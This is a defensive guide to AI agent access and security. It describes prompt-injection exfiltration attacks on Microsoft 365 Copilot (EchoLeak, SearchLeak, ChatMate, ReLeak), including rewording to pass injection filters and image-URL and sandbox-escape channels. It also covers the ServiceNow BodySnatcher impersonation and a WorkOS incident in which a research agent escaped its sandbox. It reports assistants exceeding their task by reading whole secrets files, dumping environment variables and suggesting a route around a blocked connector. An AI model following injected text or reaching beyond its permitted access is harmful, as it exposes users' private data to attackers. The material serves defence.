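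Delegated access achieves little here. A support worker has to be able to help any customer, so her rights cover all 12,000 records. A typical scope permits "read customers" without specifying which ones, so an agent limited to what both her rights and the scope allow can still read the whole table.

Now suppose that the ticket system issues a token for each ticket, limited to the customer who filed it, and that the database enforces the limit. The table compares the three designs:

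| | Service account | Delegated access as a support worker | Token limited to the ticket's customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records within reach | 12,000 | 12,000 | 1 |
| Tickets within reach | All | All that the worker can open | That customer's |
| Untrusted text | Ticket text | Ticket text | Ticket text |
| Power to change things | Email in the company's name | Email in the worker's name | Email in the company's name |
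| Outbound route | Email to any address | Email to any address | Email to any address |

All three designs fail Willison's test because the agent still has access to some private data, reads hostile text and can send mail anywhere. But a single successful attack now exposes one record instead of 12,000, and that record will usually be the attacker's own. A reviewer needs both the trifecta test, which shows whether theft is possible, and the reach calculation, which shows how much a thief could take.

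The limited token still leaves weaknesses. If the ticket system identifies customers by the sender's email address, an attacker who forges that address can obtain another customer's record. If the model reads the ticket and decides whose record to request, an attacker can use the ticket to tell it to request someone else's. Ordinary software has to identify the customer, preferably from a login, before the model sees the ticket. The agent must also start each ticket with an empty memory, or it could carry details from one customer's ticket into a reply to the next. Even with these protections, the agent could send a customer a false promise of a refund, so its ability to send email needs limits too.

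Choosing an identity for a custom agent includes deciding how to issue such a token. Restricting where the email can go is one of several controls that break the trifecta.

### How permissions pile up

Few organisations decide to give an agent access to everything, but its access usually grows through separate decisions that each seemed harmless, many of them made before the agent existed.

Oversharing is the most familiar cause with Copilot-style assistants. Suppose a manager puts a salary spreadsheet in a folder that all staff can open, because two colleagues need it and the setting is convenient. For years nobody else finds it. Then the company introduces an assistant that searches by meaning, and an employee who asks how pay works in her department gets an answer drawn from the spreadsheet. Her permissions had always included the file. Under R = U ∩ S, a careless sharing setting enlarges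 U for everyone it covers, and the assistant makes it easy to find a file that had been protected only by being hard to find. The agent's own settings will not show the problem, so the reviewer has to check the files' permissions, starting with folders open to all staff.

Broad defaults enlarge S and the list of tools. A team that needs an agent to read pull requests may connect GitHub's whole server, which includes deletion tools. Errico and colleagues found that most hosts gave users no easy way to pick a safe subset. Almost all hosts made new tools available automatically when a server added them, so an agent could gain tools after its review without anyone in the company changing a setting.

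Long-lived tokens let an application keep its access long after a user approved it. An access token usually expires quickly, but an application can also hold a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user again. Microsoft treats permission for this continuing access as part of any delegated grant, although applications on its current platform must still request it explicitly. An employee who tried a meeting assistant for a week in spring may have given it calendar access that still works in autumn.

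An agent that finds secrets in files, such as passwords and keys, can use them to go well beyond its official permissions. Claude Code asks before it runs a command. If the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the exact command, including any password, in a settings file. Apiiro, an application-security company, found 2,539 secrets in copies of this file that developers had published on GitHub, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*. Radware's *The New .env* reports live passwords and keys in hundreds of public projects, in the instruction files that developers write for coding agents. Both companies sell security products. They searched only public code, so we can infer little about private repositories from their counts. Old secrets often still work. GitGuardian found that 64% of those it first detected in 2022 were still active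 in 2025, according to TurboGeek's *29 Million Secrets Leaked*.

In a case that the security vendor NordLayer described in November 2026, an agent picked up such secrets during ordinary work. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, a quality-assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed it to a file for one GitLab access token, but the file also contained production passwords, a token for an internal human-resources system and credentials for a business-intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, and each time its contents went to the outside company that ran the model. When a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, the assistant retrieved all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more credentials.

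This account comes from the vendor whose product, AI Scout, detected the problem, so it cannot show how common such cases are. But the mechanism is plausible, and it matters when working out what an agent can reach. The assistant nominally needed only one GitLab token, but it could also reach the human-resources system and the production passwords, because the file had no separate permission for each line.

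### One integration with many customers' tokens: Salesloft Drift

Vendors also accumulate permissions. Drift, a product of the sales software company Salesloft, runs the AI chat agent on many companies' websites. Customers could connect Drift to Salesforce, where they keep CRM data, and Drift held the OAuth tokens for these connections.

Salesloft later confirmed that attackers got into its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. Google's report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), says the attackers used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce systems. They queried customer accounts, sales opportunities,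 users and support cases, then searched the stolen data for passwords, Amazon Web Services keys and access tokens for Snowflake, the data-warehouse service. Google's analysts concluded that credentials were the main target.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce. Salesloft asked customers that day to reconnect the two applications but did not indicate that anyone had stolen tokens, as Krebs on Security (2025) noted. Google published its warning on 26 August. Two days later it advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised, because the attackers had also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

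The attackers used valid tokens to query Salesforce directly. They did not have to mislead the chat agent, and Google found no vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform. Limits on what the chat agent could do would not have stopped them, so what the credential can reach needs its own entry. The email tokens had a narrower grant, which limited the attackers to mailboxes that someone had specifically connected to Drift and kept them out of others in the same company.

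Passwords typed into support cases extended the damage by giving the attacker a way into systems that had no connection to Drift. Anyone mapping a similar integration should search for secrets in the text it can read and record which outside company stores its token. A customer's inventory would have shown Drift as a single connection, but an attacker who broke into Salesloft could use the connections of hundreds of companies.

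### A blocked connector and the data behind it

In NordLayer's second case, an employee wanted an AI assistant to fetch information from Confluence, his company's documentation system, but the company's MCP connection appeared to block access to the pages. Perhaps only to save time, he asked the assistant whether creating an API token, a key that lets a program use the service directly, would provide another way in. The assistant confirmed that it would, TechRadar reports.

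The company had restricted one route to the data but left another open. The employee's own account could presumably read those pages, and a token he created would have the same access. If an agent must not read certain pages, Confluence itself has to enforce the restriction, for example by limiting who can create tokens and what those tokens can open. If the employee has a good reason to use an agent with the pages, giving him an approved way to do so makes him less likely to build his own.

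A map organised only by agent would miss this kind of gap. For its most sensitive data, an organisation also needs to list every way into each data store: the official connector, personal API tokens, service accounts, exported copies, and any browser session that an agent can control.

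## Assessing a Copilot-style assistant

A company that buys an assistant can map what the assistant can reach, but it can't inspect most of the defences that should stop an outsider from exploiting that access, because they run on the vendor's servers. The best evidence about these defences is how researchers got past them and how the vendor responded. Microsoft 365 Copilot is the best-documented case. EchoLeak, SearchLeak, ChatMate and ReLeak, four pieces of research published between June 2025 and December 2026, each showed a way to take company data out of it. In every case, the victim was entitled to read that data.

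### EchoLeak, stage by stage

Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, found EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. It published the details on 11 June, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It was a zero-click attack, meaning the victim did not have to open the email, follow a link or approve anything. The fullest account is *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, by Ravia (2025), who now heads the team.

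The attack started with retrieval. Only employees can use a company's Copilot, but anyone can email an employee. Suppose Alice asks Copilot how parental leave works. The attacker needs his email to be among the passages that Copilot retrieves for its answer. A short email on one subject would come up only when she asked about that subject, so the researchers wrote a long one that covered many subjects an employee might ask about. They did not know how Copilot's search worked internally, but in their tests it retrieved the email for a variety of questions. Apparently no defence applied at this stage, and Copilot treated a stranger's email as a possible source for an answer about company policy.

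Next, the email had to get past Microsoft's injection filter. Microsoft calls this kind of prompt injection a cross-prompt injection attack, or XPIA, and uses classifiers that should detect it before the text reaches the model. The researchers worded their instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Ordinary business mail is full of instructions to its reader, so a filter strict enough to catch this email would probably block a lot of legitimate mail too. Ravia adds that developers need good collections of real attacks to train such a classifier, and that these are scarce.

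Once the model had the email, it followed an instruction to pick out the most sensitive information in its context. The context is all the information available to the model during a conversation, including earlier messages, files and mail that Copilot has fetched, and details such as the user's name. Ravia calls the attack an "LLM scope violation" because text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. It is a form of the confused deputy problem. Access controls did not fail, since Alice was allowed to read all the data. The attacker could take only what that conversation contained, but that could be a lot if Alice had been discussing a merger.

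Two defences failed at the last stage, getting the data out. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers because a web address can carry stolen data. But the filter recognised only some ways of writing a link in Markdown, the notation the model uses to format text. It had the same gap for images, which are more dangerous because a browser fetches them without a click.

The other defence was the page's Content Security Policy, a list of sites from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser blocked requests to it. However, the list included Microsoft domains with services that would fetch an outside address on request. The researchers first found one in SharePoint, which worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found one in Teams that required no action from the victim. Her browser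 contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the data in the address. The mistake was to trust whole domains without accounting for what every service on them could do.

The email also told Copilot not to cite it as a source, so Alice would have had little reason to suspect anything.

The link filter and the Teams service had ordinary bugs that a programmer can fix, but customers buy Copilot to retrieve mail and read private files. Willison (2025) classed EchoLeak as another case of the lethal trifecta. Ravia says that, to his team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. That seems right for the chain he describes, although tighter file permissions would have reduced what an attacker could steal.

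### SearchLeak, ChatMate and ReLeak

SearchLeak began with a link instead of an email. Copilot's enterprise search page accepts a search query in its web address. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains that Copilot treated this text as instructions as well as a query, so an attacker could write a link that told Copilot to search the victim's mail and put what it found in an image address. The link led to a real Microsoft domain, so tools that block suspicious links would probably have let it through. Varonis had already found the same weakness in the consumer version of Copilot and was surprised that it worked in the business version.

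Microsoft's defence against images in answers was to convert the finished answer into plain text so that the browser wouldn't load anything from it. But Copilot displays an answer piece by piece as the model writes it, and the browser requested the image before the conversion. The request went to Bing, which was on the list of permitted sites, and Bing's image search then fetched the attacker's address. In its demonstration, Varonis stole the subject line of an email containing a security code. An attacker who gets such a code in time may be able to enter another account with it.

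ChatMate exploited a different part of the product. To work on a spreadsheet or produce a chart, Copilot writes a short program and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should contain any damage. *Phantom Keystrokes* (Fiehler, 2026) describes a Word document with invisible instructions that made Copilot run an attacker's code when an employee uploaded the file. The code then escaped through a flaw in the cloud software beneath the sandbox. Head Topics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開* reports that the sandbox had no internet access, but the server it ran on did.

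With that connection, the attacker could use the victim's access to send Copilot a request, read the answer and decide what to ask next. This made ChatMate potentially more damaging than a single theft. For example, an attacker who found a reference to an acquisition could then ask for the contract and the emails about the price. The victim saw only a harmless answer about her document. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026) traces the escape to five flaws in the sandbox and the cloud services beneath it. The main one is CVE-2026-32193. Those services also support other Microsoft cloud products, so the problem extended beyond Copilot.

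ReLeak came from the EchoLeak team, now called Cato AI Labs after the network-security company Cato Networks bought Aim Security. It consists of three separate zero-click attacks, each of which began with an email that Copilot retrieved while handling an ordinary request. Infosecurity Magazine describes the three ways out:

- Copilot put confidential information in an image address, and Bing passed it to the attacker's server (CVE-2026-124115).
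- Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing an outside address, which Microsoft's background systems then contacted (CVE-2026-124132).
- Code in Copilot's sandbox got around the network restrictions and sent the data directly (CVE-2026-78501).

The second is the hardest for a user to notice. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in the researchers' tests, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file. The researchers did not demonstrate all three in a single attack, but any one was enough.

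| Attack | Entry | What the user did | Way out | Reported | Fixed | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Outside email | Asked Copilot an ordinary question | Image address, passed on by Teams or SharePoint | January 2025 | By 11 June 2025 | None; Microsoft said no customers were affected |
| SearchLeak | Link to Copilot's search page | Clicked once | Image address, passed on by Bing | Varonis gives no date | Early June 2026 | None reported |
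| ChatMate | Document with hidden instructions | Uploaded it to Copilot | Server beneath the code sandbox | 10 February 2026 | 19 March and mid-April 2026 | Rubrik Zero Labs describes none |
| ReLeak, images | Outside email | Asked Copilot an ordinary question | Image address, passed on by Bing | 29 July to 20 August 2026 (all three) | 15 November 2026 | None known to Cato |
| ReLeak, files | Outside email | Asked Copilot an ordinary question | Microsoft's background file processing | As above | 11 November 2026 | None known to Cato |
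| ReLeak, code | Outside email | Asked Copilot an ordinary question | Direct connection from the sandbox | As above | 17 September 2026 | None known to Cato |

### What Microsoft fixed and what came back

Microsoft has patched every attack in the table. Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* says that the SearchLeak fix required no action from administrators, and Head Topics says the same of the ChatMate fix. This is an advantage of a hosted assistant. When a company runs software itself, a fix protects the company only after someone installs it, which can take months.

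The permitted-domain problem returned, however. Bing was already on the list of image sites that Ravia published in 2025, and a year later SearchLeak used it to get data out. Microsoft patched SearchLeak in early June 2026, but by 20 August Cato had reported another attack through Bing that, unlike SearchLeak, needed no click. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the June fix left the same Bing function open or Cato found a different one. Either way, the reports suggest that Microsoft closed individual routes but did not fix the general problem of trusted services fetching outside addresses.

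The sandbox also failed twice. Antipov notes that Microsoft's documentation guarantees that such sandboxes have no network traffic in or out. ChatMate got around this through the underlying server, and Cato got around it from within the sandbox a few months after Microsoft had fixed ChatMate. The causes were different, so Microsoft had not left the same bug unfixed, but a buyer who relied on the guarantee would have been wrong both times.

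Prompt injection was the weakness that recurred most consistently. Cato found that Copilot rejected a direct instruction but followed a version worded as a routine business requirement, according to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*. EchoLeak had succeeded with a similar change of wording. In the ChatMate research, Copilot declined to run code that looked suspicious but usually ran the same code when it appeared to be part of an innocent task. All these defences had to detect malicious intent from the appearance of the input, which the attacker controlled. The hidden text in the document was not one of the five flaws behind ChatMate, so fixing those flaws would not in itself stop instructions in another document from reaching Copilot.

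Others have found similar problems. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes further flaws that its author reported to Microsoft in 2025, including a way to send data out through a preview feature and an attack that persisted in Copilot's memory. Microsoft has patched these too, under CVE-2026-24299.

### Two readings of the record

In Microsoft's favour, researchers found these flaws first, Microsoft fixed them before publication, and nobody has reported a theft from a customer. The attacks also took skill. EchoLeak had to get past several defences. Rubrik Zero Labs found much of the sandbox well protected, could not reach other users' sessions from inside it, and needed a flaw in a separate cloud service to escape. Microsoft paid the team $48,000 for the report, which gives other researchers a reason to report flaws.

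Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. In their view, Microsoft has improved its defences, but Copilot can now act in more ways, so the same weakness can leak data by more routes. Cato sells products that protect AI systems and benefits if customers think the vendor's own defences are inadequate. Still, its claim fits the dates and causes in the table. Two of the three ReLeak routes used features that let Copilot create files and run code, rather than only answer questions.

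The two readings are compatible because one concerns how Microsoft responds to reported flaws and the other how well it prevents new ones. On the evidence so far, Microsoft fixes individual flaws reliably but has not stopped hostile text from steering the model. A buyer should expect more attacks of this kind.

A buyer can also expect some delay before a reported flaw is fixed. Microsoft took up to five months to fix EchoLeak and about nine weeks to fix the ChatMate escape. For ReLeak, it fixed the sandbox flaw four to seven weeks after Cato's report and the image flaw after 12 to 16 weeks. These are ranges because it is unclear which flaw Cato reported on which day. Until each fix, customers were exposed to a flaw they had no reason to know about.

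The absence of known thefts is reassuring but not conclusive. A victim of any of the zero-click attacks would have had little to notice, and researchers can say only that they have not heard of a case. Ravia reports Microsoft's statement that EchoLeak affected no customers. That statement deserves more weight because Microsoft has the server logs, and it would deserve still more if Microsoft explained which records it had searched.

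Finding such attacks may also be getting easier. Cato's researchers directed AI agents that wrote test prompts, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt, and an attacker could do the same.

### The same weakness in another assistant

Varonis attacked Atlassian's Rovo in much the same way as Copilot's search page. Microsoft and Atlassian had independently allowed links to supply instructions in the user's name.

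The two attacks got data out in different ways. For SearchLeak, Varonis had to get past Microsoft's output cleaning and then find a permitted site that would pass the data on. With Rovo, the researchers could use its web-browsing agent, which was working as intended. An assessor who checked Rovo only for the Copilot bugs, such as gaps in link filtering, would have missed this. It is better to ask how data could leave each product and work through its features with that question in mind.

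One comparison can't show how common the weakness is, especially since the same company found both flaws. But the causes were not specific to Microsoft's code. Ravia also argues that any application that relies on a language model and accepts untrusted input could be vulnerable to attacks like EchoLeak.

### What a customer can set

The customer's settings mostly determine how much an attacker could take. They would have done little to stop the four attacks from starting.

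File permissions matter most. People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* lists outdated sharing settings, public links and excessive group permissions as causes of oversharing. Correcting them protects against curious colleagues as well as outside attackers. Michael Bargury, the technology chief of Zenity, compares keeping sensitive data out of an agent's reach to a game of Whac-a-Mole and recommends concentrating on detection, though Zenity sells monitoring and so has an interest in the advice. He has a point about individual files, since staff create new ones faster than anyone can review them, but closing one folder that was open to all staff may protect thousands of files at once.

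Sensitivity labels, such as "Confidential", can keep marked items out of Copilot's answers even when the user is allowed to read them. This helps against prompt injection because the model can't leak an email it never receives, but it depends on the vendor's software applying the rule. In January 2026, Copilot Chat was found to be summarising emails labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, despite policies that should have excluded them. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that Microsoft said it had deployed a fix and that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see.

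That statement addresses the concern that colleagues could read each other's mail, but not the risk of an attacker working through the user's own access. Such an attacker would gain more from a confidential draft in the model's context than from an ordinary one. The affected customers had configured their policies correctly and could have found the problem only by testing.

An administrator can test whether labels keep content out of Copilot's answers by putting a made-up code word in several harmless emails and files, labeling them, storing them in different places, and asking Copilot about the code word from an ordinary account. If it appears in an answer, the label isn't working in that location. File permissions can be tested the same way, using an account that shouldn't be able to open the file. Vendors change their products often, so these tests are worth repeating after major updates.

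Each connector can give the assistant access to private data, text written by outsiders, or both. An administrator should remove connectors that nobody needs and limit which parts of a service the others cover.

Turning off web search removes one source of hostile text and a possible route for data to leave, but it probably would not have stopped any of the four attacks. EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the first ReLeak attack depended on a browser loading an image, and the others used file processing or the code sandbox. The assistant may still be able to contact the internet when web search is off.

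Controls on agent sharing determine who can build an agent within the suite and who else can use it. They matter because a shared agent can have its own connections and instructions, which colleagues may never examine. Antipov reports that Copilot's code interpreter is also available to agents that staff build in Agent Builder and Copilot Studio, although nobody has confirmed that the ReLeak flaws affected those agents. It makes sense to limit each agent to the person who built it until an owner has reviewed it.

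A company needs logs to tell whether an attack has happened, although logs don't prevent one. For SearchLeak, Varonis recommends looking for Copilot search links that contain web-page code or instructions to put data in image addresses. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* also suggests checking for unusual connections to Bing's image services. These checks are worthwhile, but they cover only one known attack.

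Company network logs can't capture all of these attacks. In EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the first ReLeak attack, the victim's browser made the first request, so a company's proxy might have recorded it, although the destination would have been a Microsoft site. In ChatMate and the other two ReLeak attacks, the data left from Microsoft's servers and never crossed the customer's network. To investigate those attacks, a customer needs the assistant's own logs, ideally showing every item it retrieved for each request. An email from outside the company among the sources for an unrelated question would be a good reason to look further.

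User training offers little protection against these attacks. Varonis advises users to inspect links before clicking, but the SearchLeak link led to a real Microsoft site, and the zero-click attacks had no link to inspect.

### What only the vendor can fix

A customer cannot retrain Copilot's injection filter, change how Copilot cleans its answers, edit the list of sites that its web page may load images from, or patch the sandbox or the systems that process files in the background. These were the parts that failed in the four attacks.

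Varonis says the vendor has to clean an answer before the browser displays any part of it, and should treat any permitted site that fetches outside addresses as a possible way for data to leak. The second ReLeak attack shows that generated files need the same checks as on-screen answers. The vendor also has to block the sandbox's network access at every layer, including the underlying server, so that code that escapes the sandbox still can't contact an attacker.

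Even a better filter will probably miss some hostile emails, so the vendor also needs limits that hold after the model has been misled. Such limits are harder to design for a general assistant than for a custom agent with one job, because the vendor can't know in advance which mail and files a user will want to combine.

### Questions to put to a vendor

The buyer can't answer these questions from a security certificate or a general statement that the product resists prompt injection. Where possible, the buyer should ask for a demonstration in a test account.

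1. **Which text from outside the company can reach the model, and can we exclude it?** The answer should cover email, shared files, calendar invitations, connectors and links that fill in a prompt. An option to keep outside email out of searches would have removed EchoLeak's entry point.
2. **If your injection filter misses a message, what stops our data from leaving?** The vendor should be able to name controls that work even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.
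3. **What can the assistant's answers, files and code contact, directly or through your own services?** The vendor should have checked whether any permitted service will fetch an address that somebody else supplies.
4. **Do your exclusion rules work in every location?** The buyer can check this with labelled test items in sent mail, drafts, chats and shared folders.
5. **What do the logs record?** They should show the items retrieved, the actions taken and any outside addresses contacted from the vendor's servers. The buyer should also ask how long the vendor keeps them, and whether an item still appears when the assistant doesn't cite it.
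6. **How long did you take to fix your last few serious flaws, and when did you tell customers?** If a fix takes months, customers need to know whether they can turn off the affected feature in the meantime.
7. **When you fixed them, did you look for the same weakness elsewhere in the product?** For Microsoft, the obvious follow-up is why Bing provided a way out again after the SearchLeak fix.
8. **How do you know that no customer was affected?** A good answer says which records the vendor searched, what it searched for and how far back the records went.

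If the vendor can't answer the second or third question, the company should assume an outsider may be able to extract anything the assistant can read. Buying the product can still be reasonable, but the company should give it first to staff whose mail and files would do limited harm if stolen, and only later to people such as the finance director.

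## Giving custom internal agents an identity and a boundary

A company that builds its own agent chooses which account the agent signs in with, who may use it, and which systems accept its calls. With a bought assistant, the company has to leave much of this to the vendor. Builders often make these choices at the very start, when the quickest way to get an agent working is to paste in whatever key is available.

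### Five ways for an agent to sign in

| Identity | What the agent can do | Name in the service's log | How to revoke it | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder's own credentials | Whatever the builder can do, within any limits on the token | The builder | Revoke her token or close her account | A prototype that only she uses |
| Shared key | Whatever the key allows, for anyone who holds it | The key, or nothing useful | Replace the key in every program at once | A service with no private data |
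| Service account | What the account may do, whoever asks | The account | Disable the account, which stops every program that uses it | Scheduled jobs on systems that support nothing better |
| Delegated access | What both the user's rights and the token's scopes allow | The user, plus the agent if the service records applications | Cancel one user's grant, or the agent's grants for all users | Agents that answer a signed-in person |
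| Separate identity with short-lived tokens | What the company has granted to that one agent | The agent | Disable the identity and wait for its last token to expire | Unattended jobs |

An agent prototyped with its builder's own credentials tends to keep using them after colleagues start using the agent. Records it reads for them are then logged as read by the builder. If she leaves the company, closing her account breaks an agent that others rely on, so an administrator may be tempted to leave the account open.

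A shared key is hard to replace because every program that uses it stops working until someone updates its copy. Teams therefore put off replacing it, which gives thieves more time to use a stolen key. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, and that attackers use AI agents to search GitHub for such secrets. In one case, Microsoft saw an agent go from searching to stealing data in five minutes, so replacing a leaked key the next morning may be too late.

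An agent with a separate identity doesn't need a stored password. The cloud platform that runs the agent can issue a signed statement that this program is running there, and the identity provider exchanges the statement for an access token that lasts perhaps an hour. A thief who copies the token can use it only until it expires. Short lifetimes do little against prompt injection, though, because an agent following injected instructions can keep requesting new tokens.

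A token's lifetime also affects how fast a company can shut an agent down. Many services accept a token until it expires without checking again with the identity provider. If an administrator disables an agent at 10:00, a one-hour token issued at 9:55 may work until 10:55. To stop the agent at once, the administrator also has to block it at the service or shut down the program.

An agent can have its own identity and still use access delegated by a user. The account manager signs in, the agent proves its own identity, and the resulting token identifies both. The CRM can then apply her limits and record that the agent made the request on her behalf. Microsoft's identity provider, Entra, can hold identities created for agents, so a company that uses Microsoft 365 may not need to build this itself.

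WorkOS, which sells login and user-management software to developers, recommends a separate token for each task, like the support agent's token for a single ticket. The service has to support limits that narrow, and someone has to write the code that issues the tokens. The effort seems worthwhile for an agent that reads text from outsiders and can open private records.

Whichever identity a company chooses, the model should never read the credential. Vakaris Noreika of NordLayer told TechRadar that engineers frequently tell AI assistants to retrieve credentials directly. A safer approach is for the host or tool server to attach the credential after the model requests a call. This keeps the credential out of the conversation, since an attacker could ask the model for anything that appears there.

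### Jobs that run with no user

Suppose the sales department wants its agent to run every night and email each account manager a list of her oldest complaints. The agent would run without a signed-in user, so no user's rights would limit it.

A developer could store one manager's refresh token and let the job run in her name. The job would fail when she left the company, and the CRM's log would record its overnight reads as hers. The job would also be limited to her region, so the developer would probably look for a manager with wider access.

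Giving the nightly job its own identity avoids these problems. The job needs permission to read complaints and to send mail to addresses inside the company. It doesn't need the daytime agent's rights, so the two should have separate identities even if they run the same code.

The CRM cannot apply each manager's regional limits to the nightly job, because it recognises only the job's identity. Ordinary code therefore has to split the complaints by manager and address each email. If the model did this, a sentence in a customer's complaint could cause it to send one manager's list to another. Any action that needs approval should wait in a queue until the morning.

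### When the builder is not a developer

Low-code platforms let people outside IT build agents, and many of them have never had to think about which account a program uses. Suppose Priya, who can read every personnel file, builds the human-resources agent that answers questions about leave. The platform saves her login and uses it to connect the agent to the personnel database. When the agent works in testing, she shares it with all staff. An employee who asks it who has been off work this month could then get a list of colleagues with the medical reasons.

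Priya could not have found the problem in her tests, because she was allowed to see everything the agent returned. A colleague with ordinary access would have found it in a few minutes.

In Copilot Studio, a builder can set a tool to sign in as each user or with the builder's own account. For private data, the company should require users to sign in as themselves and check that existing agents comply. If ordinary employees have no access to the database, a developer can instead provide a narrow tool that takes the employee's identity from her login and returns only her own leave balance.

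Sharing an agent should need its own approval because it changes who can use the agent's access, even when the agent itself stays the same. Builders should share an agent with their own team first, and it should be reviewed again before the whole company can use it. The review needs to be quick for simple agents, such as one that reads only the published staff handbook, or builders may turn to unapproved services.

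An agent can also be usable before anyone publishes it. ServiceNow is a platform that many large companies use for help-desk tickets and other internal requests. AppOmni, which sells security software for such platforms, found that a ServiceNow agent could run without being deployed to any chat channel, as long as it was switched on and the caller had the necessary permissions. Forgotten drafts that are still switched on therefore count as live agents. AppOmni recommends using ServiceNow's administration tool to require approval for new agents and to flag those that nobody has used for more than 90 days.

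### BodySnatcher: a powerful agent behind a weak identity check

Delegated access protects data only if the service correctly identifies the user. In October 2025, AppOmni's Aaron Costello found that outsiders could impersonate any ServiceNow user whose email address they knew. He named the flaw BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420).

Employees can use ServiceNow's chatbot, Virtual Agent, from other programs such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. The other program sends a secret with each message to prove that it is an approved connection. ServiceNow then links the sender to a ServiceNow account, and the chatbot acts with that account's rights.

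AppOmni explains that both steps were weak in the connections ServiceNow had added for AI agents. ServiceNow had shipped the same unchanging secret to every customer, so anyone who learned it could use it wherever those connections were active. The linking step required only an email address, without a further check such as a code from the user's phone. An outsider could therefore message the chatbot as an administrator without the administrator's password.

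At first this seemed of limited use. Costello could send support staff a false request in an administrator's name, but the replies went to an address he didn't control. He then found that the same connection could start AI agents. ServiceNow had given customers of its AI product an example agent that could create records in any table, including those that store user accounts and their roles. In his demonstration, the agent created an account and made it an administrator. Costello then set a password through the normal reset process and logged in.

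The agent asked for confirmation before each change. Costello could not see the question, but he could estimate when the agent would ask it and send his approval through the same connection as the request. ServiceNow accepted the approval because it appeared to come from the administrator. An approval step is useful only if it requires something that the person who forged the request cannot also forge, such as a fresh login in a separate window.

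In this attack, the agent followed instructions from someone ServiceNow had identified as an administrator, and administrators are allowed to create accounts. The attack did not depend on prompt injection, so training the model to better resist hostile text would not have helped.

In NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, ServiceNow says the flaw could let an unauthenticated user impersonate someone else and do whatever that person was allowed to do. The company rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 and classed the weakness as "execution with unnecessary privileges". That category fits the overpowered example agent, but it doesn't cover the identity check that let an outsider use it.

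AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow fixed it a week later by changing the secret and removing the example agent. ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the October update reached most of the systems ServiceNow hosts. AppOmni says hosted customers don't need to do anything, but ServiceNow also supplied updates to hosted customers with unusual configurations, so checking the installed version is worthwhile.

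The fix covered ServiceNow's own connections, so if a company made the same mistakes in connections it built itself, they would still be there. Costello recommends requiring a second proof of identity whenever an outside account is linked to a ServiceNow one. He warns that changing the setting is not enough, because the script that links the accounts also has to carry out the check.

### The WorkOS incident

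In October 2026, an outside AI agent took customer records from an internal sales tool at WorkOS. This was not a case of a company's own agent misusing its access, but it is relevant because companies connect custom agents to tools of this kind, and limits on those agents don't protect a tool that also accepts requests from outsiders.

WorkOS's sales and customer-facing staff used the tool to look up accounts. It combined data from the company's CRM, support and communication systems, so one login opened all of them. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) attributes the incident to four gaps:

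- The tool's programming interface was reachable from the internet.
- It accepted a predictable credential that developers had intended for use on their own machines.
- It did not limit how fast a caller could make requests.
- WorkOS's monitoring did not detect the activity soon enough.

The agent first got in on 25 October and retrieved records in bulk on 30 October. WorkOS discovered this later that day, after the bulk retrieval was over, when an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system. After WorkOS announced the incident on 2 November, a security researcher came forward and explained that the agent had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached WorkOS unintentionally.

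The records included business contact details, account histories, product usage data, and excerpts from sales calls, support discussions and Slack conversations with customers. In its first notice, WorkOS said it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed its production services. An independent forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence to WorkOS's logs. The claim that no copies of the data remain rests on the researcher's word.

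WorkOS removed the tool from the internet on 30 October. By the end of the next day it had also closed off the weak credential, revoked or replaced the credentials for connected services, and blocked internet access to all its internally built tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026). The company is adding alerts for unusual access, as well as controls that keep development credentials out of production. On 3 November it began regularly testing its internet-facing systems with ARTEX, the attack framework the researcher had used.

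Closing either of the first two gaps, by blocking outside access to the tool or giving it a strong credential, would probably have kept this agent out. A company should have both protections because it may not notice when one fails, such as when somebody exposes a tool by mistake. Rate limits and better monitoring would have reduced the loss after the agent got in.

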